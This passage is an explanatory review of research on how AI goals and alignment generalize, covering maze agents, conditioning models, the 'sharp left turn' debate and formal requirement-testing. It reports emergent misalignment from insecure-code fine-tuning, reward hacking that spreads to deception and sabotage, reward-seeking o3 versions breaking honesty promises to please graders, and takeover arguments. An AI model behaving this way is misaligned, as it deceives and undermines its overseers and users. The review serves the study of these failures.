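This classification depends on what the reward would be in a situation that never came up in training. If the reward came from people's ratings, the developers may never have decided whether a rating from someone full of opiates counts. The commenter knows of no better definition, but concedes in the same reply that it is "sketchy" to extend a reward function beyond the training distribution and that the definition has other flaws. For example, an agent might care about things that the training environment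 does not contain, in which case no reward defined on that environment can describe its goal.

Small agents show something like Soares's distinction, although according to another reply the two cases may not really differ, since in both the AI ended up with the wrong goal and the only question is how messy that goal is. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. It behaved as if it wanted keys and also visited chests, a combination that earned high reward only while keys were scarce. Nothing suggests that it had a distorted concept of a chest. The agent that chose the yellow gem looks more like the child with the horse, because it extended what it had learned about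 yellow lines to something similar.

Developers need to test a system on unusual examples of the thing they care about to find a distorted concept. To find a mixture of other goals, they need to change how those goals trade off, for example by making keys plentiful.

### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

When a reward is consistent with several goals, it is useful to know which one a given course of training will produce. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that look for coloured shapes in small mazes. There were 12 possible training goals, each combining a colour (red, blue or black) with a shape (cross, plus sign, diamond or ring).

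They trained 12 agents on one object each. They then trained eight copies of each agent on a second object, one copy for each of the eight red or black objects. This added 96 agents, for a total of 108. For the tests, they added a new colour and two new shapes and put each of the 276 possible pairs of objects in mazes. They ran each agent 100 times with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

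Training had never asked these agents to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating. The probability of choosing A over B then depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If an agent's scores for three objects are 2, 1 and 0, it should choose the first over the second 73% of the time, the second over the third 73% of the time, and the first over the third 88% of the time. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would not fit any set of scores. Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores predicted the preferred object 89.73% of the time. (This average includes 190 further agents that trained with an irrelevant second object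 in some of their mazes.)

Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on red crosses, for example, mostly went for crosses. But an agent trained on red diamonds mostly went for red things, and Langosco's agent, which chose the yellow gem over the red line, also went by colour. So networks don't always prefer shape, even in mazes.

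Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still valued blue objects and diamonds, although neither earned reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

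### Blocking

Psychologists have known about this last effect since the 1960s and call it blocking. In Leon Kamin's experiments, rats first learned that a noise signalled a shock. They then heard the noise and saw a light together before each shock. Later they showed little fear of the light alone, because they could already predict the shock from the noise.

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking with a simple rule. Animals learn in proportion to how much an outcome surprises them:

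change in Vᵢ = aᵢ × (λ − V_total)

Here Vᵢ is the strength of the animal's association between cue i and the outcome, V_total is the sum of these strengths for all the cues present, λ is the maximum total strength the outcome can support, and aᵢ is a learning rate that is higher for more noticeable cues.

Suppose λ is 1 and both cues have a learning rate of 0.2.

1. The rat learns about the noise alone until its strength is 0.9.
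2. The light joins the noise. The surprise is now only 1 − (0.9 + 0) = 0.1, so the light gains 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 on the first trial.

Without the first step, the surprise would have been 1 and the light would have gained 0.2 in strength. If training continues until nothing is surprising, the light ends with a strength of 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a rat trained on both cues together from the start.

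The rule also explains why one feature of a goal can reduce learning about another, which psychologists call overshadowing. If two cues are introduced together and one has three times the learning rate of the other, the faster one ends with an associative strength of 0.75 and the slower one with 0.25.

Brown and Young predict an agent's preferences in a similar way, with a method they call latent policy gradients. It gives each of the ten colours and shapes a value, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. When an object with value v is alone in a maze, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is exp(v) / (1 + exp(v)). The method simulates each stage of training in turn by adjusting the values in the direction that would earn more reward.

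For an agent that trains on a single object until its values stop changing, the result is

new value of x = old value of x + (1/τ − old value of goal) × s(x, goal) / s(goal, goal)

where x is any feature or object, s measures how similar the network treats two things as being, and τ sets how reliably agents pursue their goal. The term in brackets plays the same role as surprise in Rescorla and Wagner's rule. Brown and Young's best fit for τ was 0.698, so training pushes the goal's value towards 1/0.698 = 1.43, which corresponds to reaching it 81% of the time.

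Here is what the formula gives with their fitted similarities if every value starts at zero. (Their own simulation starts slightly below zero and stops after a fixed number of steps.)

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

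The last row contains all the effects Brown and Young observed. Diamonds retain value, red gains value, and the cross, the most noticeable shape, ends with about a third of the value it would have had without the earlier training.

The similarities are a kind of psychological measurement. Brown and Young infer them from how training on one feature changes a network's choices about another, much as Shepard inferred similarity from people's confusions.

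### How well the method works

Brown and Young compared the predicted and actual probabilities of each outcome using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for perfect predictions.

| Method | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Same probability for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Counts only the last stage of training | 0.204 |
| Counts both stages but ignores their order | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
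| Best possible fit with one value per feature for each agent | 0.125 |

The method uses the same 57 adjustable parameters for all 298 agents, each with 4.8 million weights. When an agent had a clear preference, the method correctly predicted which object it preferred 88% of the time, or 79% after Brown and Young excluded runs in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures are for agents used to fit the method, but its predictions were almost as good for agents left out of the fitting, with a divergence of 0.153. It also predicted two-stage agents fairly well when fitted only to one-stage agents.

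The table supports the claim that earlier training matters, since counting only the last stage makes the predictions much worse. It gives less support to the claim that order matters. Ignoring the order made hardly any difference on average, although Brown and Young found clear order effects when the two goals shared a feature.

These results all come from one kind of network and one training algorithm in one kind of maze, with a single agent for each course of training. Brown and Young hope to extend the approach to training large AI systems. The main obstacle is probably that they knew in advance which features a goal could have, such as whether a cross is red. Nobody has a similar list of features for "be helpful", and a language model might learn a goal based on a feature that its developers never thought of.

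### Do capabilities generalize further than alignment?

Soares's complaint about terminology is part of a larger dispute. In an earlier essay, Soares predicted that an AI system will at some point become very competent in areas far from its training, and that its alignment will not keep up. Soares calls this jump in competence the "sharp left turn" and summarises the problem as capabilities generalizing further than alignment.

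Soares argues that a system can learn the same lessons about thinking accurately from many different tasks, just as the same arithmetic applies to apples and coins. Enough varied training will therefore tend to produce general competence, whatever the details. But competence can serve almost any goal, and nothing comparable leads a system to adopt the goal its developers want. Competence can even undermine earlier safety training, because a system that plans well will predict that it can't achieve much after someone shuts it down. Soares's main example is again evolution, which produced humans who can understand reproductive fitness but don't pursue it.

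*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, adds two arguments. One is that being smart helps with almost any training task, including a faulty one. A model accidentally trained on the Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data will still end up knowing more, but a model accidentally rewarded for flattery instead of niceness may become a flatterer.

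The other argument is that smart agents correct their own mistakes but not their own values. Suppose a model learns the false idea that logarithms almost always start with the digit 2. Sooner or later its code or bridge design will fail, and it can track down the error. A model that acquires a desire to make people dependent on it will not run into such a contradiction. Whether it wants to get rid of the desire depends on its other desires.

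In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge argues the opposite. Judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, and models trained to judge outputs are often much smaller and easier to train than the models that produce them. If so, a system's sense of what is good could be reliable in more situations than its ability to act on it. A related argument is that a model already learns human concepts from an enormous amount of text, so alignment only has to point it at the right ones, which may take a few thousand examples.

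In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope challenges the evolutionary evidence. He argues that human abilities took off for reasons specific to evolution, so AI training need not produce a similar jump. Even if he is right, a system could still learn the wrong goal without such a jump, as the CoinRun agents did.

Millidge's argument has the same gap as the one about GPT-4 and happiness. A model that judges outcomes well has the relevant knowledge but may not act on it. In *Sharp left turn discourse*, Byrnes traces the disagreement between optimists and pessimists to this gap. The optimists assume that an AI is robustly motivated to be obedient or helpful, and point out that this motive can guide it in many different situations. The pessimists ask whether the AI acquired that motive in the first place.

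The two sides of the slogan therefore use "generalize" differently. Capabilities generalize if the system still succeeds in new situations, which is the application sense. When Soares says that alignment fails to generalize, the failure is often that training produced the wrong goal, which concerns the process and its product. In CoinRun, the agents' skill at dodging obstacles carried over to the new levels, and so did their tendency to go right, even through a wall. They kept pursuing the goal they had learned, which had never been the one the developers wanted.

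Capabilities and alignment are also judged by different standards. The model that learned from the Spanish Wikipedia counts as a capabilities success even though its developers wanted it to know about the weather, while the model that learned flattery counts as an alignment failure because it did not learn the one thing its developers wanted. If capabilities also had to match developers' intentions, they would often fail too, as when image classifiers relied on grass to recognise cows.

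The pessimists may still be right. A system can be dangerous with skills that nobody intended to teach it, so when comparing how well skills and values generalize, it may be reasonable to count any skill but only the intended values. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) makes the related point that if a system plans with a biased idea of what is good, a better model of the world will only help it pursue the wrong goal more competently. But this worry would remain even if skills and values carried over to new situations equally well.

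Whether values carry over to new situations less well than skills is a separate question that an experiment could answer. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* measures how well values carry over, but not skills. OpenAI gave a model extra training on documents meant to make it more aligned and found that the effect faded as the tests became less like the documents. On realistic chats and agent tasks, the model scored about the same as one trained on documents meant to make it misaligned. To compare values with skills, researchers would have to teach a skill by the same method, confirm that the model had learned both the values and the skill, and test both in equally unfamiliar situations.

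## Claims that aligned or misaligned behaviour generalizes

The claim that aligned behaviour generalizes can be statistical, meaning that a model will also behave well in cases nobody has tested, or conceptual, meaning that the model has learned something like honesty and applies it to new cases. Researchers usually have evidence for the statistical claim, but people often take their results to support the conceptual one.

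OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction, improved a model's scores on several other alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models. GPT-OSS-20B improved in areas outside its training and on general alignment tests, and it became harder to corrupt with prompts to play a bad character. Two newer models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve. It is unclear from the higher scores whether GPT-OSS-20B became more truthful or better at recognising the answers that score well on such tests.

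### Requirements as a sample

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) formalizes the statistical reading in a framework called Aligned-PAC learning. An ordinary PAC guarantee covers new examples, but only for one measure of error and one source of examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua ask whether a model that meets the requirements it was trained on will also meet requirements that weren't part of its training.

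A requirement has three parts, (ℓ, D, τ):

- ℓ(h, x) is the loss, a score from 0 to 1 for how badly model h does on example x.
- D is the distribution that the examples come from.
- τ is the highest average loss that the developers will accept.

The main example is a self-driving car. Nobody can write "drive safely and comfortably" as a formula, so developers might train the car to imitate human drivers. But hazards are rare, so a low average loss can hide a serious fault. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is hazardous. Car A has an average loss of 0.100 in ordinary driving and 0.9 in hazards, while car B has 0.101 and 0.1. Over all situations, A's loss is 0.1001 and B's is 0.1010, so the more dangerous car looks better.

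The developers could set separate limits for imitation on ordinary roads and for collisions in a collection of hazardous situations. Car A would then get no credit for imitating people better than the limit requires, so better imitation could not make up for its collisions.

Let T be the distribution of all the requirements that represent what the developers want. The aim is to find a model h that minimises

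P(average of ℓ(h, x) over D > τ)

where (ℓ, D, τ) is a random requirement from T. This is the probability that the model breaks a requirement.

To compare training with the wider family, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use a smoother measure that also counts how badly the model breaks each requirement. If r_t(h) is the model's average loss on requirement t, its risk over a collection of requirements Q is

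R(h; Q) = average over t in Q of max(0, r_t(h) − τ_t)²

and the misalignment gap is

G(h) = R(h; T) − R(h; training requirements)

If the gap is large and positive, the model meets the whole family of requirements less well than its training performance suggests. A small gap is reassuring only if the training risk is also small, because a model that breaks every requirement equally badly has no gap.

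Their Theorem 1 gives a way to estimate the gap. The developers draw N fresh requirements from T and N from the training requirements, with repeats allowed, and test the model on k new examples for each. The estimate is within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ if

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε

with both rounded up. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the developers need 3,506 fresh requirements and 10 examples for each requirement they draw. That makes 70,120 examples in all, half of them for the training requirements.

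The proof adds up two sources of error. With these numbers, the random choice of requirements shifts each of the two risks by at most 0.025, except in the 5% of cases where the guarantee fails. Judging a requirement by only ten examples adds at most another 0.025. Drawing more requirements does not remove this second error. If a model's true loss is exactly at the limit, about half of its small samples will land above the limit by chance, and the samples below it won't offset them because squared violations are never negative.

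An accuracy of 0.1 is coarse, because the measure squares the violations. Suppose developers accept harmful answers in 1% of cases, and a model meets this limit on every training requirement but gives harmful answers in 31% of cases on every new one. Its gap is 0.3² = 0.09, so an estimate of zero would still be within the guarantee. Under the formula, an accuracy of 0.01 needs 350,563 new requirements and about 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a method that checks most requirements roughly and a few in detail, so the number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³. They prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

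In a simpler test that takes less work and is easier to interpret, the developers draw fresh requirements and accept the model only if it passes all of them. If they use 60 requirements with 35 examples each (2,100 examples in total), a model whose true loss exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on over 10% of requirements has at most a 5% chance of passing. However, a good model may fail if its true loss is close to the limit on some requirements.

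These guarantees hold for any fixed model, however large or opaque, because they depend only on measurements of what it does. The developers must take the fresh requirements from T, the same source as the family they want to draw conclusions about. If T contains only requirements about conversation, passing gives no guarantee about an agent with access to a bank account. If the developers use the results to improve the model, they need new requirements for the next test.

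Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave two large problems open. One is how many requirements a model must train on before it tends to meet new ones. Their training method repeatedly puts more weight on the requirements the model breaks. They prove that, under strong assumptions, this method meets all the training requirements, but the proof does not cover requirements outside training. For 100 requirements and a modest safety margin of 0.1, the proof requires over 24,000 rounds, each of which trains a model.

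The other problem is building T so that it represents what people want. T could contain thousands of near-duplicates and still leave out something important. An AI system could propose requirements, but it might miss the same things as the model under test.

Even a perfect result would not settle the conceptual question. If human raters supply the losses and are right about every case in T, drawing more requirements will never distinguish an honest model from one that outputs whatever the raters believe.

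### From insecure code to harmful answers

Misaligned behaviour can also spread, sometimes to tasks that seem unrelated to the training. In early 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. The model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, sometimes declaring that AI should enslave people. They called this "emergent misalignment", and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

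As a control, another copy of the model trained on the same insecure code, but the users said they needed it to teach a class on computer security. That copy did not give harmful answers elsewhere. Both copies had learned to write the same code, so learning to write insecure code cannot by itself explain why the first copy gave harmful answers elsewhere.

One explanation is that the model inferred a persona. In pretraining, a language model learns to continue text by many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Someone who secretly sabotages code for a stranger who asked for help is probably malicious in other ways too, but someone who supplies flawed code for a class probably isn't. Fine-tuning on sabotaged code would then make the model more likely to write as a malicious person would on any subject.

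The reasoning resembles Tenenbaum's account of the number game. Suppose the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the assistant is helpful rather than malicious, and a malicious assistant is ten times as likely to answer an ordinary request with insecure code. After four such answers, the odds are about 100 to 1 that the assistant is malicious. In the teaching version, both kinds of assistant would supply the code, so the odds don't change. Fine-tuning does not calculate these odds, but it may have a similar effect.

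Miles Wang and others at OpenAI found more direct evidence in 2025. They identified a pattern of activity inside a model that was strongest on text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the model's answers more misaligned, and suppressing it made them less so.

Other explanations don't assume that the model has taken on a character. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. Fine-tuning shifted this activity in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. Misalignment may therefore spread because the model processes the two kinds of prompt in overlapping ways, much as a dog trained to respond to one tone also responds to similar tones.

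They also tried different learning schedules, to see if the model could learn the narrow task while the rest of its behaviour stayed better aligned. They found no strong example of this among runs that fitted the training data at least as well. Training may have an inductive bias toward a broad change because it is easier to reach than one that applies only to code. That would explain why the misalignment is broad, but not why the teaching version prevented it.

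*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes a vocabulary that assumes less than "persona". A cognitive pattern is any computation inside a model that influences its actions, and training can make it more or less influential. A pattern might be as simple as "if there is rubbish in view, pick it up". In these terms, fine-tuning on insecure code could strengthen several patterns that also operate outside programming, even if they don't form a character together.

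### What would show that a concept is behind the spread?

The teaching control is good evidence because it kept the code the same and changed what the code meant. Wang and others did the opposite, changing the content but keeping the meaning, and got a similar spread from wrong advice about health and other everyday subjects instead of code. Overlap in wording cannot easily explain both results, though overlap in the model's internal activity still might.

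Showing that a model has learned a particular concept also requires test cases where rival concepts predict different answers. Insecure code, for example, could come from either malice or carelessness. A model that had learned to be careless would get ordinary facts wrong at random, while a malicious one would be wrong mainly when the mistake hurts somebody. An average "misalignment" score that counts all bad answers alike can't distinguish the two.

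Emergent misalignment is uneven. Some questions produce many more harmful answers than others, and someone who thinks the model learned a malicious character should be able to predict which ones. Their predictions should be more accurate than those based on the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used that activity on different questions to partly predict how misaligned the answers would be.

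In ordinary training, developers reward models for passing tests, and models sometimes pass by cheating. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat in realistic coding tasks also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage their work in other situations. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but it was much less misaligned in other situations. As in the teaching control, the effect of training on the same behaviour depended on how the request framed it.

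The persona explanation fits this result, since cheating with permission is not a sign of bad character. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe another possibility, which is that a model that earns rewards by cheating may learn to aim for the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. Permission to cheat brings what the developers ask for closer to what the grader rewards, so there is less reason to separate them. Højmark and colleagues note that permission is only a partial remedy and can still have unwanted effects.

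### Models that aim to please the grader

A grader is whatever scores a model's outputs, such as a program that runs tests on code. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model can earn high reward without being reward-seeking if it has habits that happen to score well and never represents the grader.

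When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave identically. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader by fine-tuning two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Stating this in the prompt would not have worked as well, because models might disbelieve it or suspect a test. In one such case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

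They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that trained capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and it could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards finishing" | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards honesty" | Difference |
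|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The right-hand rates are for copies that believed the grader rewards honesty. Among these, the later version kept its promise more often than the earlier one, so an ordinary honesty test with a good grader might have ranked it as better aligned. That ranking would be misleading, because the comparison with the other copy shows how much of this honesty depended on the grader.

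Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in preferences that have nothing to do with morality, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader against users or developers more often than earlier versions did. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the models' choices changed much less during training. The later versions had therefore probably not just become better at following any preference they read about.

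Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The open model gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

The o3 figures describe unreleased versions of an old model, without the safety training that a released model receives. The trend also may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. The study was a course project, and Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

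Safety training may teach a reward-seeking model that graders reward honesty in the situations it trained on, without making it value honesty more. Its good behaviour would then extend only to situations where it expects the same kind of grading. Højmark and colleagues cite early support from a study by Bronson Schoen and others, in which alignment training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

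### Why variety does not settle which trait spreads

The usual way to stop an agent from learning the wrong goal is to vary its training until the wrong goal stops earning reward. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few levels was enough. This won't work against reward-seeking, because a model that aims for whatever the grader rewards can keep earning reward however developers vary the training.

Varied training tasks may even help reward-seeking to spread. Suppose developers run 10,000 training episodes. If every episode uses the same kind of task, a habit that works only on that kind can be rewarded up to 10,000 times. If they divide the episodes evenly among 100 kinds of task, a habit that works on only one kind can be rewarded at most 100 times, while a strategy that works on every kind can still be rewarded 10,000 times.

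The essay *Physics of RL* proposes this hypothesis based on a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training is diverse enough. So far, most arguments about which traits spread have been qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others, introduces a mathematical framework for testing such arguments by measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

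Reward-seeking works on every task, but so does doing what the developers intend, as long as the grader agrees with them. Training on varied tasks therefore favours both strategies over narrow habits, without favouring one over the other. If the grader is wrong in 2% of episodes, a model that follows the developers' intentions loses reward in those episodes and a competent reward-seeking model does not, so training gives reward-seeking a small but steady advantage. However, a model that has already learned from human text what people mean by "helpful" may start out trying to be helpful far more often than it seeks reward, which gives helpfulness more chances to earn reward.

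If a model behaves well after very diverse training, its developers have good evidence that it learned something general. To find out whether it learned to follow their intentions or to please the grader, they need cases where the two lead to different actions. Such cases are hard to produce in ordinary training, because the grader usually rewards what the developers judge to be right.

### Does safety require human-like concepts?

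If good test results don't show that a model has learned our concepts, it matters whether a model could be safe without those concepts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares are deeply pessimistic about this. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that current methods will produce AIs with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn high reward in training. They think the world such an AI would most want would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligent AI could take over and create it.

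The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied in an essay that year, shortly before joining Anthropic. He thinks AIs may well have strange motives but denies that this is enough to make disaster likely. He counts a motive as human-like if it uses human concepts, even if no human has it. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have a human-like motive if it wanted the things that people call paperclips.

Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The second AI will do something odd in some possible situation. But it is dangerous only if it actually meets a situation where the two concepts lead to different behaviour, and the difference is catastrophic, for example because the AI grabs power. People's concepts of honesty also differ in unusual cases. If Bob and Sally agree about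 honesty in everyday life, and you trust Sally in an unusual situation, you don't have to conclude that Bob will lie in it.

How far the two concepts can safely differ depends on how the AI uses them. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly worried about an AI that pursues some long-term outcome as hard as it can. Optimizing that hard leads the AI to the cases where a slightly wrong goal differs most from the right one, and almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. Carlsmith would instead have AIs follow instructions and reject certain actions, such as lying to their developers or resisting shutdown. Such an AI would refuse to lie now even if refusing meant that it would tell five lies later. It uses the concept to classify actions as acceptable or unacceptable, much as an image classifier sorts photos. Classifiers make mistakes no person would, but can still recognise most cats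 in unfamiliar pictures.

Developers also want AIs to pursue long-term goals, such as making money over several years. An AI that does this well will have a reason to look for harmful actions that its prohibitions narrowly fail to cover. Carlsmith accepts that this is a serious problem, but points out that it would also arise with an AI that had perfectly human concepts.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the situations that matter to be very unlike training. A more intelligent AI has more options, and new technology creates options that did not exist before. People evolved tastes suited to the foods around them, and nobody could easily have predicted from those foods that people would invent ice cream. Carlsmith replies that developers might be able to avoid such a large jump from training. They could make an AI more capable only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, test it thoroughly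 at its new level of ability, and only then give it more freedom.

Carlsmith's main complaint is that the book shows only that AIs will generalize imperfectly. Many functions fit any set of training data, but this is also true of image classifiers, which often do well on new pictures. Carlsmith also thinks that people who count an AI's strange behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard should count good behaviour as evidence that it is easier. This is fair, but the reward-seeking results are a reason to give some good behaviour less weight. If a model is honest because it expects a grader to reward honesty, we can infer little from its record about what it will do when it expects no grader.

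Carlsmith also makes a stronger claim, that being human-like effectively means generalizing well to new inputs. He wants people to judge human-likeness by an AI's overall behaviour, not by whether its internal workings resemble ours. On this definition, current models' good behaviour in new situations is already evidence that they are fairly human-like. But then human-likeness cannot also explain the good behaviour, or give an independent reason to expect more of it. Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about the drives that produce the behaviour, and two AIs with very different drives can behave alike in every situation so far.

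Carlsmith is probably right that an AI can be safe without perfectly human concepts. But it must behave well when it first has a real opportunity to do serious harm, and the statistical evidence is weakest for that situation. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's guarantee applies only if the test cases come from the same source as the cases that matter, and nobody can safely collect a random sample of real opportunities to take over the world. Developers can use simulated opportunities instead, but a capable model may recognise them as tests.

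Carlsmith proposes studying how AIs generalize between many pairs of safe situations, so that developers can learn to predict how they will generalize to dangerous ones. For example, developers could train a model to reject harmful options of one kind and measure how often it rejects other kinds. This would work only if the model is not deliberately misleading them. It would also help to know how much a small error in a model's concepts matters. There is a well-known argument that slightly wrong long-term goals lead to terrible outcomes, but Carlsmith has not seen a comparable argument about slightly wrong rules for rejecting harmful actions.

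## How people predict what a model can do

Someone who gets a few good answers from a chatbot has to guess what else it can do. Here the person is the one who generalizes, from the answers they have seen to the model's other abilities. The guess matters because people use it to decide which tasks to give the model.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern behind such guesses the "human generalization function". For a model f and a question x, they write

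b(x | f) for a person's belief that the model will answer x correctly

b(x | x′, f) for the same belief after the person has seen the model's answer to another question, x′

People carry their trust in a model over from one question to similar ones, much as a learned response carries over to similar stimuli in Shepard's experiments. For example, someone might give a model a 60% chance of solving a chemistry problem, then lower it to 40% after seeing the model fail an easier one.

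An ordinary test score is an average over questions that the tester fixes in advance. Vafa and colleagues instead weight each question by h(x | f), the probability that people will choose to give it to this particular model:

human-deployed performance = sum over x of h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

where t is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

By this measure, a better model can score lower. Suppose a user has 100 questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus.

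| Model | Questions it can answer | Questions the user gives it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Arithmetic | Arithmetic | 100 of 100 (100%) |
| B | Arithmetic and multivariable calculus | All three kinds | 200 of 300 (67%) |

The user sees model B solve some multivariable calculus problems and assumes it can also solve single-variable problems, which are easier. This would be a safe assumption about a student, for the same reason that keystone questions work on people. Model B does at least as well as model A on every question, but the user trusts B with 100 questions it can't answer.

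B still gives twice as many right answers. If a right answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one is worth −c, A is worth 100 and B is worth 200 − 100c, so B is worse only when c is above 1. In general, using a model's answer makes sense only if the chance that it is right is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% when c is 1 and 99% when c is 99.

### What people infer from one answer

To measure the function, Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, chemistry and logic.

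For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's beliefs about whether it could answer the other. People learn little about whether a model can add, for example, from its correct answer about a television sitcom. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that were more likely to change beliefs, and used mostly those.

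They then tested how well several models could predict whether a pair would change people's beliefs. The score is the probability that a model ranks a random pair that changed beliefs above a random pair that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. BERT scored 0.81, the larger Llama-2 13B scored 0.79 and GPT-4 scored 0.64.

People's generalizations are fairly predictable, but the comparison between models is unfair. BERT and Llama-2 were trained on over 18,000 judgments, while GPT-4 was given only ten examples in its prompt. The test pairs also came from those BERT had rated most and least likely to change beliefs, which probably made the task easier for BERT.

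Vafa and colleagues compared eight models' answers with people's expectations, which they estimated using BERT. With a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. With a threshold of 99%, it came last with 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca came first with 0.392. They conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

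At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. On those questions, people would have given every model roughly a 60% chance of being right, and GPT-4's figure was only a point or two higher than Alpaca's. The score also adjusts for the number of wrong answers, so making fewer of them doesn't improve GPT-4's score. Suppose a weak model gets 50 questions wrong and users trust it on 60% of those, while a strong model gets 20 wrong and users trust it on 65%. Users would wrongly trust the weak model 30 times and the strong one 13 times.

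All eight models are old, and current ones would get many more of these questions right, so the figures are out of date. But people may still find it hard to predict the mistakes that current models make.

In a smaller test with chemistry and logic questions, people did not know whether each answer came from a person or a model. They were better at predicting how other people would perform than how the models would, though only 15 people supplied the human answers.

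### Judging a model by what people find hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest that people assume what is hard for them is also hard for a model. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to an early version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%, but ChatGPT's mistakes were unrelated to how hard the problems were for people. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems people found harder, though difficulty affected these predictions about half as much as it affected predictions of another person's answers.

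In a second experiment, participants repeatedly chose whether a person or the AI should do a problem, and saw the result each time. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people were right 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% on hard ones. Giving only the hard problems to the AI is the best policy, and yields correct answers 72% of the time on average, compared with 66% for always using the AI.

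After 60 choices, 34% of participants still chose to use the AI for everything when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when the experimenters described it as a "black box" and removed the human touches. The share who chose the best policy was 55% with the humanlike version and 73% with the "black box" version. The experiment had only 117 participants, but it suggests that making an AI seem human can make its abilities harder to judge.

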